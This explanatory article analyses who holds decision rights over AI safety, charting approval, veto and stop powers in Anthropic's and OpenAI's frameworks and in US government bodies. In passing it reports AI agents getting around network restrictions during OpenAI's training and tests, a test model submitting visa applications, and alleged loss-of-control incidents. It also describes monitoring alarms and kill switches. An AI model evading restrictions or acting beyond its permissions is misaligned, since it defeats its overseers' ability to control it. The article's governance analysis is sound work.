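# Concentration of decision rights over AI safety in governments and AI companies

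## What a decision right is, and when such rights are concentrated

A decision right is the authority to settle a question so that others must act on the answer. AI companies, and the governments that deal with them, settle many questions that affect safety, including whether to train a more capable model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot), which dangers to test it for, whether the results are good enough, and whether to sell it. A single office can end up with the right to decide most of these questions. It is often hard to tell whether this has happened in a particular company or agency, because the person who signs a decision may not be the person who made it.

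The term "decision right" comes from the economics of organisations. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) define it as the right to decide on an action and to take it, and they add that "right" implies no moral approval. In their usage, a party has power when its decision will take effect. The police ultimately enforce a property owner's decisions. Companies have more modest means of enforcement, with the chief executive's office rewarding people who keep to the assignment of rights and punishing those who don't.

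### One release, four steps

In an invented example, a company has a new model ready for sale. The head of product writes a memo proposing to release it to paying customers on 1 March. The head of testing attaches a report on how much the model helps with breaking into computer networks. The company has a safety framework, which is a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on who decides whether a model is developed or released. The framework gives the chief executive the go/no-go decision on whether to train, use internally or release a model. She approves the release, and the head of engineering gives customers access. Three months later, a board committee reads a report on misuse, compares it with the promises in the memo, and sets the bonuses of everyone involved.

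Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps, all of which occur in the invented release. Initiation is making proposals (the memo), ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead (the signature), and implementation is carrying them out (the servers). Monitoring is measuring how well the deciders performed and rewarding them accordingly, which the board committee does through its report and bonuses. Fama and Jensen were writing about corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, and by monitoring they meant monitoring people. For an AI model, monitoring must also include watching the product after release.

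In the invented company, a different person or body holds the right to each step. Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", since the same people usually do both, and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They argue for separating management from control because people who don't bear most of the financial consequences of a decision may bend it to their own advantage unless somebody else approves and checks it. Bookkeeping follows the same principle when it requires that the person who sends out the bills should not also record the payments.

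Separation in this sense requires only that no individual has exclusive rights of both management and control over the same decisions. Most large organisations meet this fairly weak condition on paper. Jensen and Meckling remark that few people in such organisations hold the whole right to any major decision. A decision to release a model can therefore rarely be attributed to one person, and it is better to ask who proposed it, who approved it, who carried it out and who checked it.

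### Authority, advice, veto and override

Formal authority is a decision right that a law, charter, contract or written policy gives to a named post or body. The chief executive in the example has formal authority over the release because the framework names her post. Real authority is effective control over the decision, regardless of who holds the right on paper.

The distinction comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which models it formally in terms of who is informed. They argue that a superior can always reverse a subordinate but will refrain if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Suppose the chief executive has no time to read the test report and signs whatever the head of product gives her. Then the head of product has real authority over releases, although the framework never mentions him. She may be acting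 sensibly, since an uninformed reversal could easily make things worse. Aghion and Tirole point out that this can happen at every level of a company: shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up.

The head of testing's report is advice if the chief executive may read it and release the model anyway. If the framework forbids release without the head of testing's signature, the head of testing has a veto, which is the power to stop a proposal alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper on control of the most advanced AI, illustrates the veto with a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. The paper does not count recommending a stop, asking for a delay or publishing one's concerns as stopping anything.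 With a veto, the head of testing can block a release but cannot order one.

An override is the power to set aside another body's decision or advice. If a later clause of the framework lets the chief executive override the head of testing's refusal, the "veto" is only advice, though awkward to ignore. Readers therefore need to check the whole of a safety policy for overrides before concluding that it gives anyone a veto.

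A gatekeeper is an office that a proposal or a piece of information must pass through to reach the decider. In the invented company, this is the chief of staff, who chooses which papers go into the chief executive's folder. The chief of staff holds none of the four steps, but can leave a test report out of the folder and so prevent it from affecting whether the chief executive signs.

### What counts as concentration

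Rights over a class of decisions are concentrated when one office holds, formally or in fact, at least three of the four rights to propose, approve, carry out and check those decisions. An "office" here is a post together with the staff who answer to it. Fama and Jensen's grouping supplies a reason for the threshold: any three of these rights include at least one of management and one of control, so an office that holds three always supervises itself to some degree. The threshold is still a convention. An office that both proposes and approves decisions holds only two of the rights, but its proposals already go without independent approval or rejection. It seems better to describe that case in those terms than to call the rights concentrated.

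"A class of decisions" matters too. A chief executive who pushes through one release alone over a weekend has not concentrated anything, though someone who does it every time has. (How to count over many decisions is a problem of its own.)

A year later, the invented company's chief executive has moved the product team into her own office. She has also arranged for the misuse report and the decision on bonuses to come to her instead of the board committee. She now proposes, approves and checks releases, and other people control only the engineering, although the framework's rule on who approves a release has not changed.

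A hierarchy does not necessarily concentrate decision rights. Nearly every organisation has someone at the top, and Fama and Jensen regard hierarchy as one of the main ways of separating the steps, because lower levels propose and higher levels approve and monitor. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) raises a serious objection. Its argument is that a boss is free to reverse anything a subordinate decides, which leaves formal authority with the boss alone, while everyone below holds rights on loan. If this were true without exception, every organisation would be formally concentrated, and the term would not distinguish one from another.

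The objection is right about most internal delegation, but it overstates the case for whole organisations. A chief executive usually answers to a board that can dismiss her. Aghion and Tirole also allow for an employee whose contract gives an irrevocable right to make a particular decision, and a statute or charter can give a committee the same kind of right. Baker and colleagues themselves hold that a loan of authority can last if both sides have enough to lose by breaking the understanding. An outsider should therefore also ask, for every right on the chart, who could take it back and what they would lose by doing so.

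Centralisation is how high up in an organisation a decision is made. Jensen and Meckling measure it by the number of levels between the chief executive's office and the office that holds the decision right. If a company sends every release to a vote of nine directors, its release decisions are centralised but not concentrated, because no director can decide alone. Decisions can also be concentrated without being centralised, as when a release manager three levels down proposes, approves and checks all minor updates.

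Influence means only that people listen. A head of testing whose reports often change the chief executive's mind has a lot of influence, but the chief executive can still say no. It is hard to tell when the chief executive has lost the ability to refuse.

### Three hard cases

**A chief executive may have the right to override the safety committee without ever having used it.** Australia's government has a similar power over the boards of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia, and according to the Parliament of Australia no government has ever used it. An official review in 2023 recommended abolishing the power as a risk to the bank's independence. AAP's *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay* reported that two former governors of the bank and a former treasurer wanted to keep it. Steven Hamilton, a witness before the Parliament of Australia, argued that an unused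 power could still matter in a national crisis or a grave disagreement. One of the former governors, Ian Macfarlane, said that in his time the power "was definitely on people's minds", according to a quotation published by the Citizens Party, a political party that campaigned on the question. In 2024 the Greens secured the power's survival, according to The Nightly's *Reserve Bank*.

Rosenbacke and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of unused powers, calling a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Both views can be correct, because Macfarlane was describing how other people behave while the power exists, and Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that its holder could make it work when needed.

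The invented chief executive may never have overridden the committee for any of several reasons. She and the committee may simply agree. She may approve everything without following the committee's work, in which case the committee has real authority. Or the committee may send up only what it expects her to accept, in which case she has real authority without ever overriding it. Counting overrides can't distinguish these cases, though early drafts and messages from before the decision might. Under the definition, the override gives her formal control over approval, which is one of the four steps. Decision rights are concentrated in her only if she also controls two more.

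An adviser with no legal power whose advice is always taken resembles what British company law has long called a "shadow director". Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, defines this as someone whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. *Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) describes a demanding test. The person must control all the directors or at least a "governing majority" of them, and it isn't enough that the directors ask for advice or obey once or occasionally. In one case Witney describes, the judge found it significant that the directors were "quite free to take the offer or leave it". The Court of Appeal has read the definition more broadly, as the legal news service CMS Law-Now (2000) reported. Under that reading, the person must have real influence over the company's affairs, but it need not extend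 to all of them as long as it covers the core activities.

For AI safety, the useful part of the test is whether the decision-maker is free to reject the advice. Suppose an outside scientist has advised a chief executive on twelve releases, and she has followed the advice every time. Despite that record, the scientist has only influence if the executive reads the reasoning and sends some of it back with questions, but has real authority over approval if the executive can't judge the reasoning and signs anyway.

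An investigator who only wants to know who decides should drop the statute's exemption for people who merely give advice in a professional capacity. The exemption makes sense in a law that assigns duties and liabilities, because without it any solicitor could incur them by advising a client.

A chief executive who appoints all five members of the safety committee that approves releases may still not control its decisions. Fama and Jensen think that when a company's controls work well, it is natural for managers to nominate the board's outside members, because managers know what expertise is missing. They also expect that executives who appear dominant more often work with their organisation's controls than suppress them, but they offer little evidence for this beyond the observation that boards regularly dismiss such executives.

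The chief executive's power to appoint a safety committee's members seems to be weak evidence by itself that she controls the committee. Her power to remove them is stronger evidence. Fama and Jensen expect companies to protect the top managers who inform the board by requiring the board's consent to fire them, and the same reasoning applies to a safety committee. If the chief executive can remove members at will, they vote knowing that they could lose their seats the day after an unwelcome vote. The "governing majority" standard gives a workable rule, which counts the committee's right to approve as the chief executive's if at least three of the five members habitually vote as she directs. Five members whom she chose are still a separate body for this purpose if they serve fixed terms and have turned down two of her releases.

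### Why the question arises for AI safety

None of this is unique to AI, but who holds these rights matters more than usual in AI because few companies build the most capable models. One company's internal arrangements can therefore determine what reaches a very large number of people. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that companies currently build the models and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can examine the models and give warnings but cannot stop the companies.

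Decisions are also made quickly, and monitoring lags behind. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. When monitoring is two months late, much is left to whoever approves and carries out decisions.

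Laws do little to determine who holds these rights inside a company. Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the main American risk framework, from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary, as is Canada's code for advanced systems. The European Union is the exception in Wang's comparison, with binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. But the duties Wang lists concern documentation and passing information to customers more than who inside the company gives approval.

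An outsider who wants to know whether one office controls such decisions can work in the following order:

1. Name the class of decisions and list the rights within it.
2. Chart who holds each right on paper.
3. Look for the ways control could have drifted from the chart, through appointments and reporting lines or through agendas, information and deadlines.
4. Collect records, which are documents made in the course of the work (memos, logs, orders, minutes), and accounts, which are what participants or observers say afterwards in interviews, testimony or books. Keep what the written rules say, what the evidence shows and what someone merely alleges apart from the start.
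5. Reconstruct single decisions step by step.
6. Measure the pattern over many, since any one decision may be an exception.
7. Ask whether the concentration does harm. A single decider may also be quicker, and easier to hold responsible.
8. Choose a remedy for the particular step that has gone wrong. A veto for the head of testing does nothing about a chief of staff who holds back reports.

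## Charting who may decide inside AI companies

A safety framework usually has enough detail for an outsider to chart who has formal authority over the company's main decisions. The chart has one row for each decision: whether to start or continue training a model, whether to use it inside the company, whether to release it, whether to change the framework, and whether to stop something already under way. Four columns show who proposes the decision, who approves it, who can reverse the approval, and who is only told about it.

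The last column is there because companies often describe telling the board about a decision as "oversight". Being told about a decision doesn't give anyone the right to settle it, although a director who hears about a release can ask questions, and a majority of directors can eventually dismiss the chief executive.

A reader can fill in the chart by finding each sentence in the framework, including its appendices and footnotes, that gives a task to a post. The verb usually determines the column. People who "recommend" go in the first column, and people who "approve" or "make the final determination" go in the second. People who "oversee" go in the last column unless another sentence gives them the power to reverse a decision.

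Sentences that begin "we will" are harder to place in the chart. A promise that "we will delay development" leaves open who decides when to delay, so the entry should be "no named post". The chief executive probably makes most of these decisions in practice, having general authority over the staff, but the chart should keep that inference separate from what the company has written.

### Anthropic

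The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the safety framework of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It was the fourth revision in under five months, so readers may want to check for a newer one before relying on the chart below.

The policy gives roles to two unusual offices. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Most of the decisions involve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It describes the dangers of the company's models and the precautions against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

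| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Can reverse | Only learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | No named post | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for plans that depend on a Risk Report; the officer, for other "relevant" decisions | No named post | Board and Trust, after a report's approval |
| Use internally | No named post | As above | No named post | Board and Trust, through the next report |
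| Release | No named post | As above | No named post | Board and Trust, after a report's approval |
| Go ahead mainly because of low marginal risk | Internal experts draft the report | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust | No named post | Public, through the published report |
| Change the policy | Chief executive and officer | Board, in consultation with the Trust | No named post | Public, by the date of effect |
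| Stop or delay | Any employee can report a breach | No named post | No named post | Board, promptly, if a proven breach carries a material safety risk |

Normally, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send the report to the board and the Trust only after approving it, along with their decision and the internal criticism.

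Even in the rows that name no post under "can reverse", the board has some power, because a company's directors can normally instruct or replace its chief executive regardless of its safety policy. But they would have to use that general power after the decision had been made, and the policy sets no procedure or deadline for doing so. The Trust has no comparable general power over management.

It is less clear than the chart suggests whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has a veto. The phrase "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" most naturally means that both must agree, and a separate clause lists approving development and deployment decisions among the officer's duties. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and no rule on who appoints or can remove the officer. If the CEO can replace the officer at will, requiring the officer's agreement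 is a much weaker protection than it seems.

**Marginal risk** is the danger that a company's model adds to the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose a model could help a skilled team design a weapon, and a rival already sells one that would help just as much. The marginal risk may then be close to zero even though the absolute risk is high. A company can cite low marginal risk to justify releasing a model that it would otherwise have to hold back. Every other company can do the same by citing its rivals' models, which seems a good reason to require approval from people who don't run the business.

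Anthropic's policy requires approval from both the board and the Trust when marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. It doesn't specifically assign anyone to judge whether the role is major, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. So the officer appears to decide when a decision needs approval beyond the officer's own and the chief executive's.

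Outsiders can partly check this. Anthropic promises to include a comparison with competitors in the Risk Report whenever it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. If a report includes that comparison but doesn't mention approval by the board and the Trust, outsiders could reasonably ask Anthropic who decided that the marginal-risk argument played only a minor role.

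A second gap comes from timing. The board's and the Trust's rights apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic does not produce one for every release. A model released between reports can therefore reach customers without a decision by either body under the policy. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors in the areas the policy covers, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the board and the Trust do not have to approve it. For some powerful models that stay inside the company, monitoring can come months later, when the next report must explain how Anthropic decided to use them and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

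The Trust has more power to bring in scrutiny than to stop a model. Since April 2026, it has had the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. The Trust can also declare on its own that the public version of a report leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge it. If the report also covers a model that could fully automate Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, that declaration makes an external review compulsory. The reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment publicly. Their comments may embarrass the company, but they have no right to delay a release.

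The "stop" row is the emptiest. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The other is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Both commitments depend on judgments about rival companies, and the policy does not assign those judgments to a particular post. Anthropic also points out that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not identify who can stop a model.

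### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. An appendix on decision-making gives most of the information needed to chart who may decide at the company. The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company who review test results and precautions. The appendix defines "OpenAI Leadership" as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

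The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level could significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level could open new ones. The chart's last row comes from OpenAI's announcements in 2026, and the entry on the safety committee comes from OpenAI's commitments to two state attorneys general.

| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Can reverse | Only learns of it |
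|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training, where the framework applies | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or designee | Board | Board's safety committee |
| Use internally, where the framework applies | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or designee | Board | Board's safety committee |
| Release | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or designee | Board; since October 2025 its safety committee can also halt a release | Staff, who can request a summary |
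| Change the framework | Safety Advisory Group reviews and recommends | Chief executive or designee | Board | Public, through the published version |
| Stop a research run after an alert | Monitoring system | Safety, security and research teams | No named post | No named post |

The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations are not binding. Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the risk that remains after precautions, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI explains that the group therefore cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. There is a reasonable case for this clause in emergencies, when there may be no time to consult a committee, but OpenAI did not limit it to emergencies, and the framework already has a separate fast track for urgent risks.

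The clause also affects what evidence is available. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the group and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If leadership acts without the group, this process may leave no record of the safety argument. An investigator should therefore look for releases made without a recommendation as well as those made against one.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision when one is needed. This weakens the group's independence, but the group still has some decision rights. It settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model, approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could occur, and can call for deeper tests. The right to settle coverage could be the most important, since a model outside the framework needs no recommendation.

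On paper, OpenAI's board has a stronger position than Anthropic's over an ordinary release, because OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the board to reverse a decision or order a different course. To use that right effectively, the board has to learn of the release in time. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a particular release. If the board learned of a release late, OpenAI could still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall one whose files outsiders had already downloaded.

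The two companies' positions are reversed for changes to the rules. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval to change the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a proposed change, which then goes to leadership through the standard process. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore approve changes to the framework that limits their own power, unless the board steps in.

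The companies also treat marginal risk differently. OpenAI may lower its required precautions if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own precautions stronger than the rival's. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's, but they don't require a second approver, so leadership judges whether they are met.

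#### Which version is in force

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The press described this as a rewrite already under way, for example in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but no successor seems to have appeared by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. That second version is therefore probably still in force, although OpenAI has added practices around it.

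In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Judging by published documents, Astra reached that level before OpenAI updated the framework. OpenAI may still have met its commitment on safeguards by specifying them elsewhere, since the framework doesn't require them to appear in a new version. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive or a designee had the authority to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

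OpenAI's later statements only partly show who may decide. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Such safeguards don't determine who may approve a model's move from one stage to the next.

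OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. The company said the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation", so an investigator needs both documents and should give more weight to whichever contains a legal duty on the point at issue.

The clearest change since 2025 is in the rules for stopping an activity. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This lets people well below the chief executive stop the activity.

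The company has since built a central switch that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Either a person or a monitoring system can trigger it, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), and each research job must be registered under an approved safety case before it can run. These rights cover individual jobs on research computers and don't let the same teams cancel a model or refuse its release. Neither description identifies who approves the safety cases or who may restart a job.

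#### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that the central commitment was to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations.

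Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require further precautions, up to halting a release, even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the corporation's, but may attend the corporation's board meetings. The Preparedness Framework does not give the committee the power to stop releases, and it gives the power to reverse decisions to the board as a whole. A chart based only on the framework would therefore omit the committee's power to stop a release.

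The committee's only power is to veto a release, so the release proceeds if the committee does nothing. At Anthropic, a decision that rests on marginal risk can go ahead only if the board and the Trust approve it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The attorney general alleged "loss of control" in 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations don't change the chart of formal rights. The same article describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators, who will examine unreleased models and internal records. The evaluators belong in the chart's last column, but they will have much better access than most of the people there.

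### The other companies, and who elects the board

The frameworks that four other large developers published in 2025 are less specific about the person who decides:

| Company | Who approves a release | Who elects the board above it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body, for models that reach a danger threshold | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders together have just over half the votes |
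| Meta | A leadership team | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Shareholders, with one vote per share and no majority holder |
| xAI | No clearly named post | SpaceX, which now owns it; Elon Musk has most of the votes |

Microsoft's entry resembles OpenAI's because an executive can delegate the decision to someone the framework does not identify. Google DeepMind's and Meta's entries could describe either a committee that decides together or one that a single member dominates. An investigator would need meeting minutes or interviews to find out which.

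The right-hand column matters because whoever can replace the directors can usually outlast them in a disagreement. At Alphabet and Meta, founders have this power through special shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, all of the ten-vote kind, and everybody else has one-vote shares, the founder can win every ordinary vote when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*. This requires more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9%. A founder with 13% of the shares casts about 60% of the votes.

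Meta's controlling shareholder is also its chief executive and board chair. As chief executive, he can overrule the leadership team if it approves a release he opposes, and as controlling shareholder, he can replace the directors if they object to a release he wants. Probably no one inside the company could take the decision away from him, whatever the framework contains. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board but neither is chief executive, so the people who control the board do not manage the company day to day. Microsoft's chief executive answers to a board that he does not have enough votes to replace.

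Voting control is still not the same as a decision right over each release. Directors owe legal duties to the company, and a founder may have no interest in most of what comes before them. What a majority holding does is remove the last check on a founder who does take an interest. (Where nobody has a majority, several large shareholders may share control, and percentages alone can mislead about how much each one has.)

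OpenAI shows why a shareholding can be a poor guide to control. The OpenAI Foundation has a special right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, whatever the size of its stake, so it keeps formal control of the board. After the reorganisation it had 26% of the company and Microsoft had about 27%, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*, which presented the figure as a loss of nonprofit control. A smaller stake may still weaken the Foundation's control in practice, since the company relies on other investors for money.

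Anthropic's Trust has a similar right, which does not appear in the Responsible Scaling Policy. As the company described the Trust in 2023, the trustees can elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. This power is probably more important than any in the policy, because a board with a majority chosen by the Trust could replace the chief executive. Shareholders can change or revoke the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but only with a large enough supermajority, so the trustees' rights are more secure than an employee's.

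### How much the frameworks reveal in general

In a December 2025 study, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. It graded each framework against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries.

The criteria that bear most directly on decision rights include whether a company has a senior risk officer and a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic's current policy includes a senior risk officer but does not mention such a committee. OpenAI has such a committee, and the closest role to a risk officer in its framework is the chair of the Safety Advisory Group. But a post's existence shows little about its authority. For example, Anthropic's officer approves decisions, while OpenAI's chair leads a group that only recommends them.

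For the same reason, the scores are better evidence of how much an outsider can learn from the documents than of how concentrated decision-making is. A framework that clearly gave every decision to the chief executive could earn marks for clarity, while a company that decides by committee could lose marks because its framework doesn't describe the procedure.

The study also graded companies' written policies without testing whether the companies followed them, and some of those policies have since changed. Anthropic replaced its entire policy in February 2026, less than three months after the study appeared.

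## Charting who may decide inside governments

An outsider has to build the chart from statutes, executive orders, written delegations, charters and announcements, since governments don't publish a safety framework that lists their decisions in one place. It helps to read these sources in that order, because each can pass on only the powers that a higher source has granted. News coverage tends to start with the announcement.

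### What each document can confer

In the United States, federal officials generally need a law passed by Congress to make a private company do anything. Such a law usually gives the power to a named post, such as the Secretary of Commerce, and sets conditions on its use. Courts can set aside an action that violates those conditions. Congress has passed no broad law on AI, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* noted. Officials who want to restrict a model therefore have to look for authority in laws about other things, such as exports and government purchasing.

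Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes an executive order as a written directive from the president that tells executive branch officials to do something or stop doing it, and that cites the authority behind it. An order can direct how officials use powers they already have, and it can create committees. It normally can't make a company hand over a model for testing, unless Congress has given a power to the president personally. Some emergency laws do this, so it helps to check which law the president cites.

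A written delegation passes on part of a power that somebody already holds. Attorney General Todd Blanche used one on 13 October 2026 to establish a task force on AI cases inside the Justice Department, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, says prosecutors "should" notify the task force, if it asks, when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. The task force can therefore learn of cases early but has no right to stop them, and Blanche can presumably withdraw the memorandum as easily as he issued it.

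A charter sets out a committee's members, chair, task and deadline. EPIC, a privacy group, has published the charter of an earlier federal committee on AI, which lists members by post instead of by name and designates several of them as co-chairs. A charter can let a committee study, coordinate and recommend, but it can't give the committee a power that its creator lacked.

A committee required by statute may still have no power to make decisions. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the Commerce Secretary is responsible for setting up the committee. A president can't repeal the section alone, so the committee's existence is fairly secure, but its members only give advice.

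An announcement confers no legal power over anyone outside the government, but it can matter a great deal inside, because officials whom the president can dismiss usually try to do what he wants. An announcement is better evidence of who has the president's confidence than of who has authority.

### The White House adviser, from Sacks to Clayton

In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, announced that the investor David Sacks would be his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. KUNR describes the job as advising the administration on policy. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), an executive order, gave the post a formal role by making the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto a member and co-chair of that council, which has up to 24 members. As co-chair, Sacks could shape what the president heard, but the role didn't let him approve or refuse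 anything on behalf of an agency.

Sacks gave up the adviser's post in March 2026. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that his term as a special government employee, a temporary status, had expired. He still co-chairs the science council. The 2025 order ties that seat to the post he left, so a later order or appointment presumably lets him keep it. An investigator should look for that document.

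No successor seems to have taken the title for about six months, yet the White House kept making AI policy. An unnamed source told Reuters that four people had produced the executive order then in preparation, with input from companies (Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, 2026, *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount*): Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; her deputy Walker Barrett; the science adviser Michael Kratsios; and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but it suggests that decisions never had to go through the "czar".

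On 4 October 2026 Trump gave the role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Clayton kept his existing post, so his position on paper is quite different from Sacks's. The director heads the country's intelligence agencies as a group and oversees the National Intelligence Program, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. These substantial powers concern intelligence work, and none appears to let Clayton approve or stop a company's model.

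### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton's new role is to chair the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose name follows Trump's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* described a charter with three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering
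- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce

The same report lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. Most public information about the charter comes from press reports, so the membership list may be incomplete.

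The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force must give Trump a report on AI risks and what the federal government should do about them by about 12 February 2027. It may also have to dissolve by then, since CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* cites a White House statement that the group was "formally established" for 120 days. Under either reading, Clayton's platform is temporary unless Trump extends it.

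The work is already divided. Michael's committee is designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks, Kupor's deals with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's deals with law enforcement and responsibility. Sacks will lead a study of risks, according to CNA, so the former adviser can still influence what the president reads. Clayton and Cairncross also run a working group on the companies' voluntary accord with the White House. Members of the Force met the companies about the accord on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

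#### Does the Force have any legal power?

The "Super Intelligence Force" seems to have no authority of its own. Trump did not say what authority the group would have when he announced it, according to El Cronista. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, reported that the Force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Clayton told CNBC that enforcement against any wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department.

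The Force has nevertheless used the language of a regulator. In October, Stan reported, its four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force couldn't fine a company that ignored such a warning. Ferguson's commission, the FTC, might be able to if the conduct broke a law it enforces, and a company would know that when it received a letter with his name on it. But he would keep that power if the Force dissolved, because it comes from the FTC.

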